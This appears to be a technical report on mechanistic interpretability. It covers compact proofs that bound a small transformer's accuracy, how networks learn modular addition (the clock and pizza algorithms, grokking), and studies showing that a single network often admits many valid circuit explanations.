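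| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, smaller numbers treated as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table also replaced by a simple pattern plus an error allowance | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper but looser error allowance | 2 million | 31.6% |

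The last two proofs save no operations at this size. They handle attention in ways that should save operations in larger networks, but Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to check the copying step, so that check still requires multiplying the matrices out. They tried 102 proof strategies on each network: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants.

They also applied the strategies to another 604 networks, trained on sequences of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

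### Length and tightness as a measure of an explanation

Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation of a network by both the length of the proof it allows and the tightness of the bound. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same bound, or a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. Both criteria are needed because anyone can prove in one line that a network is at least 0% accurate, and brute force gives a perfect bound without any insight. Getting a tight bound from a short proof is much harder, because the proof has to replace millions of separate checks with a few facts about how the network works. ARC's surprise accounting involves a similar trade-off, but measures both sides in bits.

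To test the idea, they estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the free values it has to fill in by checking the network. The count is about 2³⁰ for brute force, 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof and between 2¹² and 2¹³ for the sub-cubic ones, so the shorter proofs leave less unexplained. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a proof that enumerates more cases tends to be longer and to have more free values.

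A better test keeps the type of proof fixed and varies how well the explanation fits. Some of the sub-cubic proofs assume that the attention table follows a single pattern, in which only the size of the attended number matters. The 151 networks vary in how closely they fit this pattern, and a closer fit tends to give a tighter bound. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this fit accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

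Across all the proofs, those that use more understanding tend to give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that these proofs also compress the network more, which loses detail unless the network can be compressed perfectly. Bounds are therefore a fair way to compare understanding only among proofs of similar length.

Such a grade is attractive because it doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising, partly because they can grade causal explanations from any other method. (Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself.) A number can also serve as a target for automated search, as Gross argued in the talk *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute, 2024). But a high grade may not bring new insight. Gross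 and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new discoveries about the network.

### Errors with no structure

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix in the network they studied most closely, and what remained looked random. The product of these remainders has little effect. Its entries differ by at most 1.85 within any row, while a number that is one step larger raises the attention score by about 7 on the same scale.

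A short proof can't use the figure of 1.85, because finding it requires the very multiplication that the proof is trying to avoid. It has to work out a limit from cheaper facts about the matrices, and the limits can be far too high:

| Method | Limit on the difference within a row |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 (exact) |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Combine the largest amount by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
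| Pass worst-case differences from matrix to matrix | 97 |
| Combine the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

Going from 30 to 40 raises the score by only about 70, so if the noise could be as large as 97, the proof can't even establish that the network attends more to 40 than to 30.

An invented example shows how worst cases outgrow typical ones. Suppose 100 values are each off by 1, and a neuron multiplies each of them by 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. If all the errors push in the same direction, the total is off by 10. If their directions are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is typically off by about 1. Now let another layer combine 100 such totals in the same way, and then another:

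| Layer | Worst-case error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 |

A proof can rule out the worst case only by giving a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless because they know of no pattern that explains the cancellation, and they suspect that in many networks no short, readable explanation exists. The errors would then limit what could be proved even from a perfect account of the rest of the network's computation.

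### Attempts to go further

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, which include arithmetic on a clock face. Two earlier teams had published incompatible explanations of the same network, which made it a good case for a stricter test. These networks are still small, and their tasks are purely mathematical.

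Another approach is to change the network. In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *40*, Gross counted noise among the biggest obstacles to larger proofs and described projects that try to suppress it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network a little further. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a forthcoming paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. If fine-tuning works, it could make networks easier to verify, but the proof would apply only to the altered network.

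Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that, as of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. Gross and colleagues see this as part of the wider problem of explaining large models, because a compact proof has to start from a faithful explanation.

### Whether a guarantee asks too much

ARC funded this approach but came to doubt it. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that "the notion of proof is too strict" for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with its behaviour. Proving that something has no structure is also notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though treating the digits as random suggests it. ARC prefers mechanistic estimates, which assume no structure beyond what someone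 has pointed out. Its estimate for the four-number transformer roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and it comes much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs do.

ARC's objection is hard to answer when the goal is to measure accuracy on random inputs. Running the transformer on 10,000 random sequences would usually give its accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points, which is far more informative than a guarantee that it is at least 95.3%. The guarantee also can't rule out rare, dangerous failures, because they could be among the almost 5% of inputs it doesn't cover.

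The case for proofs is stronger when an adversary may be choosing the inputs. The proofs on the transformer divide the possible inputs into groups and bound the performance on each group, so they can give a guarantee for any mix of valid inputs. An average over random sequences is little guide to performance on a mix that an adversary picks. A mechanistic estimate is also open to revision, and it could be badly wrong if the network contained an unnoticed backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger). This is partly why ARC wants to build its explanations during training. A proof needs only the finished weights, and its bound would still hold if the network had a backdoor, though it might be looser.

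## Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. This is written 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), since dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Any positive whole number p can replace 12, and the answers then range from 0 to p − 1.

Modular addition has become a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability. Several teams have analyzed very similar, sometimes identical, networks, yet they describe the algorithm differently.

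### Grokking

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could suddenly start answering unseen examples correctly, long after fitting all their training examples. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues tried to explain it by working out what one such network computes.

The network adds numbers modulo 113. It has one attention layer and one ordinary layer of 512 neurons, and its input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the others stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%.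 Networks trained without weight decay or a similar technique did not make this jump. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

### Adding by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues read from the trained weights places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The frequency k is the whole number of times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p − 1. An ordinary clock has p = 12 and k = 1.

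To add two angles that it holds only as coordinates, the network uses the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c by how closely c's point lines up with the result:

score = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value. The network needs no separate step to reduce the sum modulo p, because adding p to a number moves its point around the circle k times, back to where it started.

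For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. With k = 1, the coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which are the coordinates of 1. The table shows the scores at each of the three possible frequencies.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
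| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The waves all reach their peak of 1 at the right answer and cancel elsewhere. Combining frequencies matters more as p grows. With p = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its nearest neighbour on the circle.

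### What happens when frequencies are removed

Nanda and colleagues found the waves by taking Fourier transforms of the weights. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Weights without structure would spread over all 56 possible frequencies, but the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, used only six. Later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

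Periodic weights could still be a by-product of something else, so the researchers removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. It rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, but fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, when they kept only those five. Deleting the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five waves (a cosine and a sine for each) raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

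This is strong evidence that the network depends on those waves. The fit is looser for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by 3%.

The same tools show that the network memorised its training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy hardly changed, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage, even on memorised pairs. The general algorithm was therefore forming long before test accuracy jumped. The jump came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would come.

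A later paper, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the stages differently, based on a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. In this account, the memorising network already contains a messy version of the waves, and the only unseen pairs it gets right at that point are training pairs in reverse order, such as (5, 3) when it was trained on (3, 5). Weight decay then prunes the weaker frequencies in each neuron while the strongest keeps growing. The network's weights were still growing overall when it began to generalise, whereas those of Nanda's network were already shrinking.

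### The clock and the pizza

The angle-addition identities multiply a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by attention weights that depend on the input. A layer of ReLU neurons has no such direct way to multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, so that it averages the two inputs. Both networks learned to add modulo 59, but the one with constant attention used a different algorithm from Nanda's. The paper calls Nanda's algorithm the clock and the other one the pizza.

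The pizza algorithm works with the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, these pairs all have the sum 4:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 2 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 7 and 9 | 8 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

The midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices. Doubling the midpoint's angle turns both 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock into 4 o'clock, which is the answer. The network needs only absolute values to do the doubling, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, as in the second exclusive-or network.

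The two algorithms produce different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite points such as 5 and 11, so the pizza algorithm cannot identify their sum. No two points are exactly opposite when p = 59, but the factor can still be as low as 0.03. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. With a single circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

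Zhong and colleagues used several measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One measured how much the right answer's score depends on the difference a − b, from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Another compared the effects of small changes to the two inputs' embeddings, which should be the same in a network that averages its inputs. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with standard attention. Finally, when the researchers isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores and the clock formula about 75%.

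They then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms side by side.

Both descriptions assume that the embeddings form circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies, including Zhong's. But only 34% of Zhong's one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on held-out pairs passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings included lines and more complicated curves. A network that merely mixes two frequencies in one direction would also fail the test, so the networks that failed need not all use a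 different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

### The middle layer as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every input through the middle layer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons perform this step. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, which sets where on the circle the neuron responds most. Its output weights form another wave with a phase of almost exactly 2φ.

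ReLU cuts off the negative half of a wave, and the clipped wave contains a component at twice the original frequency. Because the output phases are doubled too, these components reinforce one another when the neurons' outputs are added, and the rest cancel. With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

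A real network has a limited number of neurons, so each one acts like a rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Four neurons with phases a quarter-turn apart give |cos t| − |sin t| as the score for c = 0, which is the pizza approximation. This estimate is crude. At t = 22.5° it gives 0.54, while the target, cos 2t, is 0.71. But in the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the error of the whole sum was only 3% to 5%.

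They also applied the compact-proof method of Gross and colleagues, but could only guarantee an upper bound on the error of between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. As with the transformer that finds the largest number, the guarantee is much weaker than the actual performance. The pattern also varies between training runs. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. In those 100 networks, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

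Yip and colleagues also explained why the clock formula fits the full set of scores from a supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula does (0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Most neurons also respond weakly to a wave at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)), which is largest for nearly opposite points, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. A network can therefore use the pizza algorithm and still produce clock-like scores, so its outputs alone aren't enough to identify its algorithm.

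### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modular sum into sums with smaller moduli. For example, to find 8 + 11 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the answer must also be 3, 7 or 11. The answer is therefore 7, the only number on both lists.

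This exact method fails when p is prime, because p has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the example modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, and only 1 is in both groups.

As it stands, this template excludes rather little, since the definition sets no limit on how wide a group may be. Its strength lies in a prediction about the number of frequencies. If a network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

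m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for p = 113 and eight for p = 11,300. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks followed that trend closely. McCracken and colleagues tested plain layered networks and transformers with one to four layers, on both prime and composite p. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons' values with fitted waves and keep perfect accuracy, although later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula.

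Unlike the other networks, those with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings use all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Many of the same researchers later downloaded two of Zhong's own networks, one of each type, and examined the values entering the middle layer (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In both networks, the values for neurons that share a frequency lay on the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, doesn't arise in practice. As far as the published comparisons show, no independent team has tested this. The two sets of measurements don't contradict each other, because Zhong and colleagues looked mainly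 at the final scores and at how those scores respond to changes in the inputs.

Whether the two networks use one algorithm or two depends largely on how much detail the description should include. The common template is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p. It does not predict which pairs a network would get wrong if it lost all but one of its circles, but the pizza formula does.

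### Why training produces waves

Describing the finished network does not explain why training produces waves. In 2023, Andrey Gromov wrote down a set of weights that solves the task, using neurons that square their input and carry one frequency each. Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that trained weights are roughly single-frequency, not that trained networks follow his formula.

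Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, showed that a solution using every frequency achieves the largest possible margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. If training favours large margins, it should favour waves. However, the proof relies on an unusual penalty on the weights, and it describes the final solution but not how training reaches it. Kunin and colleagues (2025) address the training process. According to He and colleagues' summary of that theory, neurons that are still dormant maximise a measure of usefulness, while active ones minimise a loss function.

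He and colleagues follow individual neurons through training. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has a magnitude and a misalignment, which is the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase. Training reduces the misalignment, and the better aligned a frequency is, the faster its magnitude grows. Larger magnitudes also grow faster, so an early lead widens. As a simplified example, suppose two magnitudes start at 0.02 and 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to its square. When the larger reaches 1, the smaller is still just under 0.02. One frequency therefore comes to dominate each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one.

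The theory also gives the final scores when the neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, in suitable units, the right answer, 1, scores 2.5. The answers 6 and 3, which are twice the inputs modulo 7, score 0.75, and the rest score −1. The false peaks at 6 and 3 come from a factor like the one in the pizza formula. They do no harm once the weights are large enough, because the network's final step magnifies differences between scores.

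Most of these proofs assume neurons that square their input, small initial weights and training on every possible pair, so they leave out the conditions that produce grokking. To defend the squaring assumption, He et al. trained a network with ReLU and then replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, no better than guessing among 23 answers. Only the part of the function that treats x and −x alike seems to matter, which makes it less surprising that descriptions based on squares and on absolute values both work. He et al. extend part of the theory to ReLU, but not to a transformer with attention.

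Theories of this kind also start by writing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes what a full explanation should derive. It tries to start from statistics of the training data, find which of them dominate the early updates to the weights, and show that these statistics select the waves.

### Why this task is a favourable case

The main findings have held up in several kinds of network. These networks represent numbers as points on circles at a few frequencies, the waves at those frequencies line up at the correct answer, and removing them destroys the network's ability to do modular addition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) found similar algorithms even when each weight could take only two or three values, though the added noise made them harder to interpret. The networks that don't represent numbers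 on circles remain the largest gap.

The task's symmetry made much of this possible. Adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one step around the circle. A shift like this changes only the phase of a wave, so a Fourier transform separates the problem into frequencies that researchers can study almost independently. Researchers also know the right answer for every input, and there are few enough inputs to check them all.

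Other tasks lose some of these advantages. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known formula of this kind. Combining reorderings of objects keeps the symmetry but makes it more complicated. The order of the inputs matters, unlike in modular addition, and some of the representations have to be larger matrices than the circle rotations that can represent numbers in modular addition.

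Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks multiply such matrices much as Nanda's network adds angles. Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, which sorts the reorderings into groups. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used compact proofs to address this disagreement.

It is also uncertain how much an exact theory of modular addition would help explain larger networks. Simon and colleagues expect a general theory of training to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. Mathematicians had worked out the right set of waves for modular addition long before anyone trained a network on it, but nobody has an equivalent for ordinary text.

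## One behaviour with many valid explanations

Researchers still disagree about whether the same modular-addition networks use one algorithm or two. Better measurements could settle this, but only if the accepted tests of an explanation rule out every candidate except one. Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data allow only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if no rival passes the same tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate, and found that nearly every network had many explanations that passed.

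### What the algorithm is and where it sits

A mechanistic explanation has to state what algorithm the network carries out and where in the network each step takes place. In the strategy Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that still gives the network's answers after they delete everything else, and then work out what each neuron in it does. In "what-then-where", they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables.

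The first exclusive-or network in this report is small enough to show both:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

Count any value above 0.5 as "on". Then h₁ is on when at least one input is 1 (OR), and h₂ is on when both are (AND). There are two ways to describe the last step:

- Account A: the output is on when OR is on and AND is off.
- Account B: the output is on when exactly one of OR and AND is on.

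The accounts agree on all four inputs because AND is never on while OR is off. Researchers can still tell them apart with an intervention, which means replacing an activation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. An interchange intervention takes the replacement from a run on another input. For example, h₂ is 1 on the input (1, 1). Using that value in a run on (0, 0), where both neurons would otherwise be 0, changes the output to 0 − 2 = −2, which is off. Account A predicts this result and account B does not.

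The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Four inputs give 16 possible swaps for each variable. Account A matches the network on all 16 for both variables, and account B matches it on 15.

The location of a computation can be ambiguous too. Adding a neuron h₃ that copies h₁ and changing the output to y = h₁ + h₃ − 4h₂ leaves the answers the same. Deleting either h₁ or h₃ also leaves them the same, so three different circuits give every answer correctly. Interventions are a stricter test here. On the input (0, 1), setting h₁ to 0 leaves the output at 1 because h₃ is still on, whereas an explanation that places OR in h₁ alone would predict 0.

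### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they listed every way of interpreting the neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, which gave 45,543 interpretations in all, or about 536 per circuit. They also tried the reverse approach, which starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a match in the network. They tested only two algorithms, but both passed every interchange intervention, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

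Some of these explanations differ less than one might expect from the totals. For another network of the same size, the paper lists all 24 readings of one circuit. They fall into six groups of four, and within a group every neuron has the same value on every input. The gates within a group differ only for combinations of values that never occur, like accounts A and B above, and this part of the study used no interventions to separate them. For the same network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed the intervention test, but they form two pairs that differ only in whether a neuron stands for a statement or its negation.

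The remaining differences are real. The six groups differ in where they divide a neuron's activations. A neuron that adds two inputs has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, so a cut at 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut at 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The two remaining formulas also describe different computations. One computes the answer directly from OR and AND, while the other computes the answer and then redundantly combines it with OR again.

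As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These are undercounts because the search covered only circuits that excluded a substantial part of the network. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons.

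When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Stricter training reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Why nobody can list the circuits of a large network

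The exclusive-or network has 18 connections, which form 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible subsets. With five neurons in each hidden layer, it would have 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as networks grow, so the question is whether a cleverer method could avoid it.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham have studied this question using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the computation needed to solve them grows with their size. Méloux and colleagues cite this work as evidence that listing all the circuits in a complex network is computationally intractable, and that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits. Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case, so they don't rule out a fast method for the networks that training produces.

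In practice, researchers use shortcuts that judge components one at a time. These can find a circuit that works, but they can't show that it is the smallest or the only one. In the network with the copied neuron, a method that removes a component whenever the behaviour stays the same without it will remove the first copy it tests and keep the other. The circuit it finds therefore depends on the order of the search as well as on the network.

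### Causal abstraction and maps that fit anything

Interchange interventions are part of a more general theory. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, proposes that theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. One aim is to guard against "just-so" stories that have no basis in how the model works.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables and meets two conditions. Every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network, and intervening on the algorithm must have the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. In the example above, the map compares h₁ and h₂ with 0.5 and labels the results OR and AND.

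Large networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers let the map recombine the activations before it reads them. They usually allow only linear recombinations, such as rotations, but the definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without the restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

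- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the argument is that a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, because each input leaves its own pattern of activations. The map identifies the input from its pattern and gives the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. If a swap produces a combination of values that no input produces, the map can always translate that combination back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore passes every test by computing the algorithm itself.

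The second assumption matters most here. The small exclusive-or network violates it because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give the same activations, so no map could recover x₁ from them. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly satisfy this assumption if the numbers are exact. They concede that the third assumption can fail in theory, since some networks may be unable to produce every output.

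The theorem only says that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also trained maps to see whether they could find one. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, it fitted language models from the Pythia family perfectly even when their weights were random. It also fitted models with 31 million and 70 million parameters that never learned the task, though less well at the end of training than at the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

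One reply is to go back to linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the fit of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope from a sound method. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but can't justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some features non-linearly, which a linear map would miss.

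Another reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. This safeguard is useful but incomplete, because in their main experiments the maps did work on inputs held back from training. One algorithm, which begins by copying its first input, never fitted well, scoring about 50% with every type of map on a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it, so the claim about "any algorithm" means that a suitable map can exist even if a search fails to find it.

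The theorem is mainly a reason to distrust explanations that rely on very flexible maps. It doesn't undermine an explanation that assigns each variable to specific neurons in advance. But simple maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their competing explanations by assigning logic gates directly to neurons.

### Circuits in pretrained language models

Two studies from 2026 looked for the same problem in language models that other people had trained. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a copying task in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and should continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the task's tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed sample. An automated method searched for circuits by removing the connections that affected the output least.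 They ran it three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but these differences are not enough to conclude that the models copy rare tokens in a different way. Connections found in only one frequency band also improved performance in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations could also be swapped between bands. Repeated searches within one band gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

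This negative result could mean that the tests were too weak to find a difference. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, deleting components had shown that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and the tests detected that difference. The tests could still miss very small effects, and they did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

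A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of each selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

These findings are milder than those of Méloux and colleagues, because the circuits differ in structure but seem to carry out the same computation. Even so, finding two different circuits does not show that a model uses two mechanisms.

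*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) follows up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. In the demonstration, the model Qwen3-32B answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, then "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons. To find out how many neurons in such a group are needed, Yavuz chose groups of 12 in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each.

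The questions took two steps to answer. For example, to answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to identify Simba to get to Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into a run on the two-step question. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba in this example, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

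| Model | Questions where the group changed the preferred answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The whole group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly favoured the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it favoured the right answer more strongly. Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs to be tested on new data.

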